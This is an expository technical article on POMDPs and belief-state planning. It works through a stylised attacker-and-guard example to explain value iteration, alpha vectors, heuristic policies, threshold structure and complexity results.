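├── on  (0.70) → 6/7 ≈ 0.86
│       ├── on  (0.75) → 26/29  ≈ 0.90
│       └── off (0.25) → 26/89  ≈ 0.29
└── off (0.30) → 2/9 ≈ 0.22
        ├── on  (0.59) → 66/89  ≈ 0.74
        └── off (0.41) → 22/183 ≈ 0.12
```

The value of 0.71 with two looks came from these seven beliefs alone. Ten looks need 2,047.

No belief in this tree ever repeats, so there are exactly as many reachable beliefs as histories. The belief is always above 2/3 after the light has been on and below 4/11 after it has been off, so the current belief shows what the last light was. Undoing the last update gives the previous belief, which shows the light before that, and so on back to the start. An attacker who remembered only the belief, to unlimited precision, could therefore reconstruct every light seen so far. Beliefs still have the advantage of lying on one line, whereas histories have no comparable order.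 The best payoff changes only gradually along the line, so the answer at one belief is a good guide to the answers at nearby beliefs.

The list of reachable beliefs can also be finite, for example when a patrol follows a fixed round, an attacker sees certain points on it without error, and the only uncertainty is where the patrol began. *Contributions on complexity bounds for Deterministic Partially Observed Markov Decision Process* (2023) covers such problems, where chance affects only the starting state, and quotes Littman's bound of (1 + n)^n reachable beliefs for n hidden states. That is 9 for two states, 64 for three and about 26 billion for ten. Any POMDP can be put in this form by making every future chance event part of the hidden starting state. The paper notes that this enlarges the state drastically, so the conversion does not make the problem easier.

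### A defender who reacts to something outside the model

The hidden state must include anything the defender reacts to, just as it had to include the memory of the guard who never stays away for more than three periods. Suppose a supervisor sends the guard to the gate whenever the light has been off for two periods in a row, and two attackers both believe the guard is present with probability 22/183 (about 0.12). The first attacker started at 2/3 and has seen the light off for two periods. The second started at 2/9 because of a tip-off and has seen the light off only this period. In the next period the guard is certain to be at the gate in the first case, but will be there with probability 0.45 in the second. The belief about the guard's position therefore no longer determines the probabilities for the next period, and it cannot serve as the state of a Markov decision process.

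Adding to the state whether the light was already off one period earlier repairs the model. The attacker sees the light, so this gives them nothing more to guess. Delayed observations cause a similar problem, and Hauskrecht mentions delays as a case in which the ordinary belief is insufficient. If the attacker sees the light through a camera that runs two periods late, the next picture depends on where the guard was last period. The attacker then needs a belief over pairs of the guard's previous and current positions.

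Enlarging the state doesn't make the problem a Markov decision process if the defender chooses a new strategy in response to the attacker's policy, because the transition probabilities then depend on the policy the attacker is trying to compute. Hammar and colleagues solve the defender's problem with the attacker's strategy held fixed, and their method doesn't cover this case.

### Rewards that give the state away

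The standard belief update uses actions and observations and ignores payoffs. Krishnamurthy explicitly assumes that the player knows the table of costs but does not see the cost incurred in each period. *Reconciling Rewards with Predictive State Representations* (2021) defends ignoring payoffs on the ground that rewards in a POMDP exist to rank behaviour and are not part of the environment. But a burglar often does see his payoff. Izadi and Precup (2005), in *Using Rewards for Belief State Updates in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, argue that rewards can help identify the hidden state. In their experiments, including rewards in the update could make planning faster and solutions better.

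The guard example avoids the problem because watching costs 1 wherever the guard is, and a strike, which does reveal the guard's position, ends the game. Suppose instead that watching costs 3 when the guard is present, because hiding takes more effort, and 1 otherwise. An attacker who believes the guard is present with probability 2/3 watches, notices the cost, and then sees that the light is off. If the cost was 3, the guard was present before the latest move, so the new belief is 4/11 and a strike is worth 2.7. If it was 1, the new belief is 2/23 and a strike is worth 8.3. An attacker who ignored the cost would hold a belief of 2/9 in both cases. The equivalence theorem still holds for policies that use only the light, but they discard what the cost reveals. The attacker can use that information by treating the payoff as part of the observation o, so that the joint probabilities P_π(s′,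 o | s, a) account for it in the belief update.

### Continuous hidden states

Some hidden quantities, such as the battery charge of Mareddy's patrol drone, vary continuously. The belief is then a probability distribution over a continuous range of values, which a finite list of numbers generally cannot describe. The POMDP can still be reduced to a belief MDP. *Near Optimal Finite Model POMDP Approximation of Controlled Diffusion with Partial Information* (2026) uses this reduction for a hidden quantity that drifts at random, and Saldi and colleagues show that the best attainable values of the POMDP and the belief MDP coincide.

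A best policy may not exist, even if some policies come as close as one likes to the best value. *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMDPs with Continuous Spaces* (Kara, Bayraktar and Yüksel, 2025) gives sufficient conditions for one to exist. The set of actions must be compact (closed and bounded, if actions are numbers), the cost must be bounded and continuous, and a small change in the belief or the action must cause only a small change in the probabilities of the next belief. Saldi and colleagues show that the last condition holds, for example, if the state's movement varies continuously with the current state and action, and the probability of every set of sensor readings varies continuously with the state. A sensor with smooth random noise meets the sensor condition. A sensor that reports the exact charge does not, because two slightly different charges never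 produce the same reading.

Even when a best policy exists, the belief may be a poor summary of the history. *Problems with Partial Information* points out that the history after k readings is a finite list of numbers, whereas the belief is an entire distribution, so storing the belief instead may save no memory. The main exception is a quantity that moves linearly, with normally distributed noise in both its movement and its readings. If the starting belief is normal, every later belief is normal too, and the attacker needs to remember only its mean and variance.

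## What does the best policy look like over all possible beliefs?

The Bellman equation has to hold at infinitely many beliefs, but the complete solution of the guard example consists of four short formulas, one for each of four plans. This is possible because the expected payoff of any fixed plan is a straight line when plotted against the belief.

### The value of a fixed plan

A plan here is a complete set of instructions for a limited number of periods. It gives a first action, then an action for each possible observation, and so on. For example, a plan could be "watch once, then strike if the light is off and leave if it is on". An attacker can follow this plan without computing a belief, so its average payoff depends only on where the guard is now and the probabilities of later events.

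We can therefore work out the payoff separately for each hidden state. If the guard is absent now, the chance that the guard is present next period with the light off is 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04, and the chance that the guard is still absent with the light off is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. The plan is then worth −1 + 0.04 × (−10) + 0.42 × 10 = 2.8. If the guard is present now, these chances are 0.08 and 0.14, and the plan is worth −0.4. An attacker who believes that the guard is present with probability p therefore expects −0.4p + 2.8(1 − p) = 2.8 − 3.2p.

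The pair (−0.4, 2.8) is the plan's alpha vector, the list of its payoffs by hidden state. In general, if a plan starts with action a and continues after observation o with a plan whose alpha vector is α_o, then

α(s) = R(s, a) + γ × Σ_o Σ_s′ P_π(s′, o | s, a) × α_o(s′),

and its expected payoff at belief b is Σ_s b(s) × α(s). The belief enters only as a set of weights, so the payoff is linear in the belief. With two hidden states it is a line, with three a plane over the triangle of beliefs.

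With finitely many actions and observations and a fixed number of periods, there are finitely many plans. Each plan's expected payoff is linear in the belief, and the value function gives the payoff of the best plan at each belief, so it is the maximum of finitely many lines or planes. Smallwood and Sondik (1973) proved this in *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* and used it to compute exact solutions. The value function is piecewise linear because each plan is best over a range of beliefs. It is also convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never passes below the graph. Kaelbling and colleagues describe the three-state case as a bowl made of flat facets, possibly tipped on its side.

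### Solving the guard example

Value iteration finds the best plans by allowing the attacker one more look in each round. Before the first round, the attacker may not look, so the only plans are to strike, worth 10 − 20p, and to leave, worth 0.

In the first round the attacker may watch once and then strike or leave. This adds four plans.

| If the light is on | If the light is off | Payoff if the guard is present now | Payoff if the guard is absent now |
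|---|---|---|---|
| leave | strike | −0.4 | 2.8 |
| leave | leave | −1 | −1 |
| strike | strike | −7 | 1 |
| strike | leave | −7.6 | −2.8 |

The plan in the top row beats the other three whether the guard is present or absent, so we can drop those three without changing the value at any belief. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025) describes this as the standard way to prune alpha vectors. The strike, leave, and one-look plans remain.

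In the second round, the attacker may watch and then follow any of these three plans, with a separate choice for each light. Of the nine combinations, seven are worse than the one-look plan in both states. The other two are the one-look plan and a two-look plan, in which the attacker watches, strikes if the light is off, and otherwise follows the one-look plan. The two-look plan is worth −0.4 + 0.72 × (−0.4) + 0.06 × 2.8 = −0.52 if the guard is present now and 2.8 + 0.36 × (−0.4) + 0.18 × 2.8 = 3.16 if the guard is absent, so its line is 3.16 − 3.68p.

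A third round adds nothing. A plan with up to three looks is worth 3.18 − 3.77p, which exceeds the two-look plan only when p is below 0.25, and an attacker with such a low belief does much better to strike. (No single plan beats the three-look plan in both states. At every belief, though, some other plan is better, and computer programs find such cases by solving a small linear programme.) Since another round leaves the value function unchanged, the function satisfies the Bellman equation, and the equation has only one bounded solution. The exact answer is therefore:

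| Belief that the guard is present | Best plan | Value |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.419 | strike | 10 − 20p |
| 0.419 to 0.75 | watch, and watch once more if the light is on | 3.16 − 3.68p |
| 0.75 to 0.875 | watch once | 2.8 − 3.2p |
| above 0.875 | leave | 0 |

Each boundary is the point where two neighbouring lines cross. For example, 10 − 20p equals 3.16 − 3.68p at p = 6.84/16.32, or 0.419.

An attacker who had to decide immediately would strike at any belief below one half that the guard is there. Under the best policy, the attacker sometimes watches first instead. At a belief of 0.45, a strike has an expected payoff of 1, but watching is worth 1.5. Even an attacker who is 85% sure that the guard is there should look once before going home.

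At the starting belief of 2/3, the value is 3.16 − 3.68 × 2/3 = 0.707. The attacker looks and strikes if the light is off. If the light is on, the belief rises to 6/7, just under the leaving threshold of 0.875, so the attacker looks again, then strikes if the light is off and leaves if it is on. About 48% of attackers who start at this belief end up striking, and the average number of looks, including those by attackers who leave, is 1.7. An attacker who could see the guard would expect about 6.7, roughly ten times as much as one who sees only the light.

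The player can follow these instructions without doing any arithmetic at the gate. Kaelbling and colleagues point out that, in general, a player who has chosen the best plan for the starting belief can follow it from the observations alone.

### Problems with no last period

The guard example has no fixed end, but two rounds of value iteration solve it because a third look never raises the attacker's expected payoff. Suppose a look cost 0.1 instead of 1. An attacker who was certain of the guard's presence could watch until the light went off and then strike, which is worth about 3.0. Leaving would never be the best choice, and the best policy would set no limit on the number of looks. Each round of value iteration allows only one more look, so its estimate would get closer to the true value function every round but never reach it.

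In an infinite-horizon problem with discounting, the value function is still convex, because it is the limit of the finite-horizon value functions and a limit of convex functions is convex. It is also continuous, according to Krishnamurthy. But Kaelbling and colleagues note that it may have infinitely many facets, so it need not be piecewise linear with finitely many pieces.

Sawaki and Ichikawa (1978), in *Optimal Control for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes over an Infinite Horizon*, show that for any tolerance there are a value function with finitely many linear pieces and a policy with finitely many regions that come within that tolerance of the best. Hauskrecht gives the usual test for when to stop value iteration. If two successive rounds differ by at most ε at every belief, the later one is within γε/(1 − γ) of the true value function. With a discount factor γ of 0.95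 and a largest change ε of 0.01, the error is at most 0.19.

Some infinite-horizon problems have simple exact solutions. With discounting, the best policy in the tiger problem is to keep listening until the tiger has been heard two more times behind one door than behind the other. If listening is right only 65% of the time instead of 85%, the required difference rises from two to five. The number of alpha vectors depends on the details of the problem, and in bad cases it grows very rapidly from round to round.

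### What convexity means for information

A convex value function means that free information never hurts a player who uses it well. An observation splits the predicted belief into several new beliefs that average back to it, and by Jensen's inequality, the average value of those new beliefs is at least the value of the predicted belief. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* (2018) gives an even simpler proof, which is that the player could always ignore the observation and act as before.

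At the gate, watching once from the starting belief of 2/3 moves the belief to 6/7 with probability 0.7 and to 2/9 with probability 0.3. The values at these beliefs are 0.057 and 5.56, which average 1.71 when weighted by their probabilities. The value at 2/3 is 0.71, so watching raises the attacker's expected value by 1, exactly the penalty for watching. The Bellman equation requires this equality at any belief where watching is the best action and the guard's movement alone would leave the belief unchanged.

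Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026), in *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, measure what observations are worth over the whole problem by subtracting the value of the best plan that ignores them all from the value of the best policy that uses them. An attacker who ignored the light would have no reason to wait, because the guard's movement only pulls the belief towards 2/3. This attacker would strike at beliefs below one half and leave at beliefs above it. An attacker who uses the light does the same at beliefs below 0.419 or above 0.875, so the light is worth nothing there. It is worth most at a belief of one half, where its value is 1.32 after the penalties for looking are subtracted.

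Convexity means that an attacker at one half expects no more than one who has even odds of being told "present" or "absent". The first expects 1.32, and the second expects the average of 0 and 10, which is 5. An uncertain attacker can still do better than a certain one, because an attacker who is certain that the guard is present expects 0.

*Value of structural health information in partially observable stochastic environments* (2019), which studies the inspection of ageing structures, proves that under the best policy perfect information about the current state is worth at least as much as a noisy observation. It also shows that a decision-maker should always observe when observing is free and informative. These results apply at the gate only if the defender does not change the rota in response to the attacker's better information.

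### Two shortcuts and what they get wrong

Exact solutions are often infeasible to compute, so people use simpler rules. *Acting under Uncertainty* (Cassandra, Kaelbling and Kurien, 1996) compared several of them in simulation and on a mobile robot. Two well-known rules start from the ordinary MDP, in which the player sees the state. The guard example is small enough that we can calculate each rule's payoff exactly.

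One rule is to pick the most likely state and act as if it were certain. At a belief of 2/3, the most likely state is "present". If the attacker chooses only between striking and leaving, it leaves and gets 0, missing the 0.707 it could get by using the light. Under another reading of the rule, the attacker does whatever would be best if it could see the guard there, which is to watch, since the guard may go away. It then watches until the first dark period, when "absent" becomes the more likely state, and strikes. This is worth 0.51. The policy does fairly well, but it never leaves, so it keeps watching after two lit periods, when the best policy would leave, and the extra looks lower its payoff.

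*Parametric POMDPs for Planning in Continuous State Spaces*, a thesis on robot navigation, warns that acting on a single assumed state can cause serious errors when uncertainty is large. At the gate, an attacker following the rule would strike at a belief of 0.49, where striking is worth 0.2 and watching is worth 1.36.

The QMDP rule, named after the Q-functions that list the value of each action in each state, does use the whole belief. It assumes that the player is uncertain now but will see the state from the next period on. Hauskrecht writes its value as

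max over a of Σ_s b(s) × Q(s, a),

where Q(s, a) is the payoff from taking action a in state s and then playing as well as someone who sees everything. If the guard is present, watching has a Q-value of 5. If the guard is absent, it is −1 + 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 10 = 7. The rule therefore values watching at 7 − 2p, which is 5.67 at the starting belief and eight times the true value.

The error also leads to bad decisions. Under the rule, the attacker never leaves, because 7 − 2p is always at least 5, and strikes only when 10 − 20p exceeds 7 − 2p, which happens when the belief p is below 1/6. Suppose the attacker starts at a belief of 2/3 and the light is off at the first look. The belief falls to 2/9, where a strike is worth 5.56 and watching is worth only 2.3. But the rule's estimate for watching is 6.56, so the attacker watches again. From the starting belief of 2/3, the attacker keeps watching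 until the light has been off for two periods in a row.

| Rule, starting from a belief of 2/3 | What the attacker does | Payoff the rule predicts | Actual average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy | looks up to twice | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Most likely state, strike or leave | leaves | 0 | 0 |
| Most likely state, with watching | watches until the first dark period, then strikes | 5 | 0.51 |
| QMDP | watches until two dark periods in a row, then strikes | 5.67 | −5.2 |

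An attacker who follows the QMDP rule looks about 12.6 times on average. The strike has an average payoff of 7.4, which is less than the total cost of the looks, so the attacker would have done better by neither looking nor striking.

A camera that showed the guard from the next period on would be worth 4.96 to an attacker who otherwise has only the light. This is the difference between 5.67 and the 0.71 from the best policy without a camera. A camera that also showed the guard in the current period would be worth 1 more, giving the attacker the same 6.67 as one who always sees the guard. Hauskrecht proves that in general the true value is never above the QMDP value, which is never above the value with full sight. The QMDP value is therefore a useful upper bound even where the QMDP rule chooses actions poorly.

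The QMDP rule assigns no value to gathering information because it assumes that the information will arrive next period whatever the attacker does. *Hindsight is Only 50/50* proves that rules based on the fully observed MDP fall short of the best policy whenever the information from an action is worth more than the reward given up to get it. Hauskrecht notes that the QMDP rule may still choose such actions. At the gate it chooses to watch, but only because watching is also how the attacker waits for the guard to leave.

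### When a threshold is guaranteed

The best policy at the gate is a threshold policy. It switches action when the belief crosses a fixed level, here 0.419 or 0.875. Such a policy is easy to store and follow, and if we know in advance that the best policy has this form, we can search for one or two numbers instead of a function over all beliefs.

For problems in which one action ends the game, part of this follows from convexity. The value function is convex and never below the line 10 − 20p, and it equals that line at the beliefs where striking is best. A convex function that is never below a line and meets it at two points must equal it everywhere between them, so the beliefs where striking is best form a single interval. The same argument applies to leaving. *POMDP Structural Results for Controlled Sensing* (2017) proves the general version, in which the set of beliefs where stopping is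 best is convex for any number of hidden states.

Suppose that striking is best when the guard is certainly absent and leaving is best when the guard is certainly present. The interval for striking then starts at 0, the interval for leaving ends at 1, and watching fills any gap between them. Any two-state problem of this kind has at most two thresholds, whatever the probabilities of the light and of the guard's movements. When each look reduces the attacker's payoff by 0.1, the interval for leaving is empty and only one threshold remains.

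The intervals also shrink as the attacker gets more time. The threshold for striking is 0.5 with no looks allowed, 0.429 with one and 0.419 with two, because each extra option to look makes stopping now less attractive. *Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes. Problem Sets and Internet Supplement* (2016) calls this the nested structure of stopping sets. The nesting depends on the game ending when the player stops. In the tiger problem, opening a door puts the tiger behind a random door and play continues, so the sets need not be nested. With one step left, an agent who is more than 90% sure where the tiger is opens a door. With two or three steps left, the agent should listen whatever its belief, and with four it should again open a door at some beliefs.

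When no action ends the game, a threshold policy needs stronger conditions to be optimal. *Adaptive Learning for Moving Target defence* (Datar and Dujardin, 2025) studies a defender who cannot tell whether an attacker has taken over a server, and who can pay to reset it and regain control, after which play continues. It proves that the defender's best reply to a fixed attacker is to reset once the belief that the attacker is in control passes a threshold. The proof relies on three properties. The defender's prospects steadily worsen as that belief rises, resetting gains more when the attacker is in control than when the defender is, and a defender who was more suspicious before a piece of evidence is still more suspicious after it. *Learning Security Strategies through Game Play and Optimal Stopping* also shows that the best strategies in its intrusion game have threshold properties, and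 its algorithm learns faster by searching only strategies of that form.

With three or more hidden states, beliefs no longer lie on a line, so "above the threshold" needs a definition. Suppose a guard can be far away, nearby or at the gate. One attacker thinks "far away" and "at the gate" are equally likely, and another is sure that the guard is nearby. Neither belief is clearly more alarming. *Multiple Stopping Time POMDPs* (2017) replaces the threshold with a switching curve that separates beliefs where stopping is best from beliefs where continuing is best. The proof requires conditions on how the states, observations and payoffs are ordered, and realistic problems may not meet them. *Sequential Event Detection Using Multimodal Data in Nonstationary Environments* (2018) reports that its detection problem does not meet all of them, and establishes a threshold only in a special case.

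## Why is a continuous belief space expensive to solve?

The guard example took two rounds of value iteration and a little arithmetic because it has only two hidden states and two observations. If the guard could be at any of 100 posts, the Bellman equation would look the same, but solving it could be beyond any computer. The reason depends on the solution method. A grid of beliefs grows with the number of hidden states, a tree of histories grows with the number of periods, and exact value iteration can produce an enormous number of plans.

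### Grids and the number of hidden states

One way to handle infinitely many beliefs is to compute values at a finite set of them. A regular grid of resolution r contains every belief whose probabilities are all multiples of 1/r. In the guard example with r = 10, these are the beliefs 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, which makes 11 points. With n hidden states, choosing a grid point means sharing out r equal units of probability among n states, and the number of ways to do this is

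(r + n − 1)! / (r! × (n − 1)!).

| Hidden states | Points at r = 10 | Points at r = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 21 |
| 3 | 66 | 231 |
| 10 | 92,378 | 10,015,005 |
| 20 | about 20 million | about 69 billion |
| 100 | about 4.3 × 10¹³ | about 2.5 × 10²² |

Halving the grid spacing roughly doubles the number of points with two states, but multiplies it by 108 with ten states and by almost 600 million with 100 states.

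Even 43 trillion points cover the beliefs over 100 states badly. At r = 10, a grid point can give a positive probability to at most ten states. An attacker who has no idea which of 100 posts the guard is at gives each post a probability of 1%. The nearest grid points give 10% to each of ten posts and zero to the other 90. A regular grid that contained this attacker's belief would need r = 100 and about 4.5 × 10⁵⁸ points. The number of grid points grows rapidly with the number of states, which computer scientists call the curse of dimensionality. Dobson, Jog and Shiu (2026), in *Quasipolynomial-Time Planning for Decodable POMDPs*, explain that a grid fine enough to guarantee a good plan grows exponentially with the size of the problem.

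The number of hidden states can grow quickly with the number of guards. One guard who may be at any of ten gates gives ten states, but ten gates that each have their own guard, present or absent, give 2¹⁰ = 1,024. At r = 10, the grid then has about 3.7 × 10²³ points. If the guards move independently, each light depends only on its own guard, and the attacker's starting belief treats the guards as independent, then ten separate probabilities describe the belief, and 11¹⁰, or about 26 billion, points are enough. This fails if the guards share a rota, because a light at one gate is then evidence about the others.

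### Trees and the number of periods

An attacker who starts from one known belief can use the tree of reachable beliefs instead of a grid. The tree for the gate grows from 2,047 beliefs after ten looks to about 2.1 million after twenty. If the attacker could choose between two places to watch from, each belief would have four successors, and the tree would have 1.4 million beliefs after ten looks and 1.5 trillion after twenty. This growth is called the curse of history.

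The size of the tree does not depend on the number of hidden states, so an attacker who faces 100 possible posts but has time for only three looks at one light needs 15 beliefs. The size of the grid does not depend on the number of periods, so an attacker with two hidden states can use a grid even with no deadline. Problems with both many hidden states and many periods take the most computation.

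Writing down a policy can be as hard as finding it. Lusena, Goldsmith and Mundhenk (2011), in *Nonapproximability Results for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, point out that a policy table with one entry for each sequence of observations takes exponential space as soon as there are two possible observations. No algorithm can print such a table quickly, so their theorems about policies that use the whole history concern only the value of the best policy.

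### Plans and the number of observations

Exact value iteration needs neither a grid nor a tree, because each alpha vector gives the payoff of a plan at every belief at once. The cost lies in the number of plans. A new plan consists of a first action and, for each observation, one of the plans from the previous round. With N old plans, A actions and O observations, one round can therefore produce

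A × N^O

new plans. With two actions and two observations, the count starting from a single plan runs 1, 2, 8, 128, 32,768, and the next round has more than two billion. The number of observations matters more than the number of actions because it is the exponent. With three observations, the count runs 1, 2, 16, 8,192 and then about 1.1 trillion.

Pruning can remove most of these plans. In the guard example, striking and leaving end the game, so each round turns N plans into N² plans that begin with a look, plus those two. Without pruning, the number of plans grows from 2 to 6, 38, 1,446 and 2,090,918. With pruning, it is 2, 3, 4 and 4, at which point the solution is complete. Pruning helps only if most plans are useless, which is not guaranteed. According to *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, the value function can have exponentially many pieces. An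 exact algorithm then has to keep a plan for each piece, even with pruning.

Every method also has to update beliefs. With 100 states, one update takes about 100² = 10,000 multiplications per action. Doing this for two actions at each of the 43 trillion grid points takes about 8.5 × 10¹⁷ multiplications, or about ten days on a machine that performs a trillion per second.

In larger models, even a single exact belief update is infeasible. CAGE-2 is a benchmark in which a defender protects a simulated network of 11 computers against an attacker with a fixed strategy. Le and Stadler (2025), in *Learning Optimal Defender Strategies for CAGE-2 using a POMDP Model*, count about 10³⁹ states, because the state records, for each computer, the attacker's access, the services running and the services the attacker has found. The exact update sums over all of these states for each possible next state,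 about 10⁷⁸ terms in total. Le and Stadler instead estimate the belief from a sample of states and train a defender on these estimates, which outperformed the top method on the benchmark's leaderboard. They could not compute the optimal strategy, so it is unknown how far from optimal their defender is.

### How hard the problem is in the worst case

A better algorithm might avoid all this growth. Complexity theorists have studied whether one can exist by sorting problems into classes. A problem is in P if some algorithm solves it in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. NP contains the problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Every problem in P is in NP, and every problem in NP is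 in PSPACE. A problem is complete for NP or PSPACE if it is in the class and a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every other problem in the class. Most computer scientists believe that no complete problem for either class has a polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) shows how the complexity of finite-horizon problems depends on the player's information. When the input is the full set of probability and payoff tables and the number of periods is limited, the problem is in P if the player sees the state, NP-complete if the player sees nothing, and PSPACE-complete if the player receives partial information.

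The proof that Lusena and colleagues present for the player who sees nothing can be restated as a burglary. An alarm panel has n switches, and the burglar sets each one up or down, in order, without seeing anything. The installer has chosen one of m wirings at random. Each wiring uses up to three switches and has a safe position for each, and the alarm stays silent if at least one of these switches is in its safe position. The burglar can be certain of success only if one setting of the switches keeps the alarm silent under all m wirings. Deciding whether such a setting exists is 3SAT, a standard NP-complete problem, so an algorithm that quickly found the best plan for every burglary would also solve 3SAT quickly.

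The same construction shows that approximate answers can be hard to find too. If no setting works for all m wirings, the burglar's chance of success is at most 1 − 1/m. Lusena and colleagues place m² such panels in a row, each with its own random wiring, and reward the burglar only for getting past all of them. If one setting works for all the wirings, the best plan always succeeds. If not, with ten wirings and 100 panels, the chance of success is at most 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. Even a very rough estimate of the best plan's value would distinguish these cases, so no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a plan worth even 1% of the best one unless P = NP.

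Partial observations make the problem harder because the player has to prepare a response to every sequence of observations. Lusena and colleagues prove that a polynomial-time algorithm can estimate the value of the best policy to within a fixed percentage only if P = PSPACE. Their proof uses payoffs with no fixed upper limit. Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi (2022) note in *Planning in Observable POMDPs in Quasipolynomial Time* that when payoffs are limited to between 0 and 1, estimating the value to within a fixed amount is still PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in PSPACE.

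Computing in advance does not solve the problem either, since Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis show that even after unlimited advance computation, a player most likely cannot carry out an optimal policy with polynomial memory and polynomial time per move. An attacker could finish the calculation and still need too much memory to use the result during the attack.

Simpler policies are easier to store, but the best of them may still be hard to find. Mundhenk's *The Complexity of Optimal Small Policies* (2000) proves that finding the best policy with a short description is complete for the complexity class NP^PP, which contains NP and lies within PSPACE. Lusena and colleagues consider policies that use only the latest observation. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can always find one that does at least as well as the average policy of this kind.

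In all of these theorems, the input size is the size of the tables, which can be misleading for networks. The earlier network of twenty servers has about a million states, but a description of how each server affects the others might fit on a page. Lusena and colleagues prove that when the input is a compact description like this, no polynomial-time algorithm can solve the problem or approximate its value to within a fixed amount, even for a player who sees everything. Their proof needs no unproved assumption, but it uses payoffs too large to write out in full.

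### Problems with no deadline

When the number of periods is unlimited, some questions about POMDPs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers them correctly in every case. Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning and Infinite-Horizon Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems*, prove this for the question of whether a POMDP has a policy worth more than a given amount. Their result covers payoffs that are discounted, added up without discounting or averaged over time.

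Lusena and colleagues outline an argument that no algorithm can estimate the best average payoff in a POMDP without observations, even roughly. For any computer program, one can construct such a POMDP whose best average payoff is close to 1 if the program eventually stops and close to 0 if it runs forever. A rough estimate of that payoff would therefore reveal whether the program stops, which no algorithm can decide for every program.

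With discounting, the exact question is undecidable, but the value can be approximated to any accuracy. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a policy worth at least 5 exists. An algorithm can estimate the best value to within 0.1, then 0.01, then 0.001. These estimates eventually settle the question if the true value is 5.0004 but never do if it is exactly 5, though the attacker would hardly care about so small a difference. The 1999 paper says that its results also apply to approximation, but the journal version by Madani, Hanks and Condon (2003), *On the undecidability of probabilistic planning and related stochastic optimization problems*, limits this claim to undiscounted payoffs.

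The undiscounted case matters for a burglar who loses nothing by waiting forever and cares only about eventually getting in. *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs* restates the known result that no algorithm can estimate the highest probability of reaching a target to within one third for every POMDP. However, algorithms can approximate the highest probability of never reaching a bad state, such as being caught, for every POMDP.

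The paper's main result is that the probability of reaching a target can also be approximated if the current state, the action and the observation together determine the next state. An attacker who can see a guard but does not know whether the guard is diligent or lazy meets this condition, because the guard's type never changes. The attacker at the gate does not meet it, because even an attacker who knew that the guard was present and then saw the light on could not be sure that the guard was still there.

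In the guard example, the penalty for watching has the same effect as discounting, so we can approximate the value however many hidden states we add. The best policy looks at most ten times on average, so the probability that the attacker is still watching after h looks is at most 10/h. Since a strike yields at most 10, forcing the attacker to leave after h looks lowers the expected payoff by at most 10 × 10/h, which is 0.1 for a limit of 1,000 looks.

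### What these theorems do not show

A worst-case theorem rules out a fast algorithm that does well on every problem, but fast algorithms may still do well on many, as Lusena and colleagues note about their own results. The hard problems in the proofs encode logical formulas, which the problem of guarding a warehouse usually does not.

A problem can be hard to solve even if an algorithm can approximate its value. Suppose payoffs are between 0 and 1 per period and the discount factor is 0.95. Ignoring everything after period h changes the value by at most 0.95^h/0.05, which falls below 0.1 after 104 periods. A tree with one continuing action and two observations has about 2 × 10³¹ beliefs at that depth. With a discount factor of 0.5, five periods are enough and the last level has 32 beliefs.

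Researchers have therefore looked for conditions that make planning easier. One is that the player can reach only a small part of the belief space, and Hsu, Lee and Rong, in *What Makes Some POMDP Problems Easy to Approximate?*, relate the cost to the number of small regions needed to cover the relevant beliefs. Golowich and colleagues instead require every observation to be informative. For any two beliefs b and b′ about the current state, they compare the probabilities of the next observation, which may differ less than the beliefs do. The condition, called γ-observability, is

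(difference between the observation probabilities) ≥ γ × (difference between b and b′),

where each difference adds up the absolute gaps over all observations or states. In the guard example, raising the probability that the guard is present by 0.1 raises the probability that the light is on by 0.06, so γ is 0.6. For a fixed γ, Golowich and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a policy within a chosen distance of the best in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any polynomial but far more slowly than an exponential. It works because observations make old evidence irrelevant, so the player can plan from a short window of recent actions and observations.

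The window can still be long. By the theorem, with S hidden states, the correct belief and one that started from equal probabilities differ by at most S × (1 − γ⁴)^t on average after t observations. For the gate, this guarantees an average error below 0.01 in the probability of a guard after 34 looks, and there are 17 billion possible sequences of 34 lights. In the earlier example of two attackers with very different priors, three looks were enough.

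γ can be 0 even when every two states produce different observations. Suppose a guard lights one of four lamps each period, choosing with equal chances between lamps 1 and 2 in the north, 3 and 4 in the south, 1 and 3 in the east, and 2 and 4 in the west. If the guard stands still, an attacker can easily tell any two positions apart over time. But an attacker who thinks the guard is equally likely to be in the north or south expects each lamp with probability one quarter, and so does one who thinks the guard is equally likely to be in the east or west, so γ is 0. Golowich and colleagues prove that planning remains hard in general when only pairs of states are distinguishable. They also prove that their algorithm's running time cannot be improved by much, assuming that 3SAT takes exponential time.

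Dobson and colleagues replace observability with a weaker condition. A problem is ρ-decodable if some way of guessing the hidden state from the latest observation alone is right with probability at least ρ, whatever the state is. At the gate, the best way is to guess "absent" whenever the light is off, and "present" five times in six when it is on. This is right with probability 0.75 whether the guard is there or not, so at least one of five guesses is right with probability above 99.9%. If the attacker knew which guess was right, they could forget everything earlier. They don't know, so the algorithm keeps a probability distribution over when the last correct guess happened, along with the recent history. For a fixed ρ, this too gives nearly optimal plans in quasi-polynomial time. The best ρ for a given problem is easy to compute, whereas computing the best γ is NP-hard.

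Good observations help exact planning much less than approximate planning. Bovy, Probine and colleagues (2026), in *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs*, prove that exact planning over a finite horizon remains PSPACE-hard even if the player sees the true state with probability 1/2 in each period. The state may still stay hidden throughout, with a probability of about one in a million over twenty periods, and the exact optimum depends on what the player would do then. An approximate plan can ignore so unlikely a case, and this kind of problem meets Dobson and colleagues' condition with ρ = 1/2.

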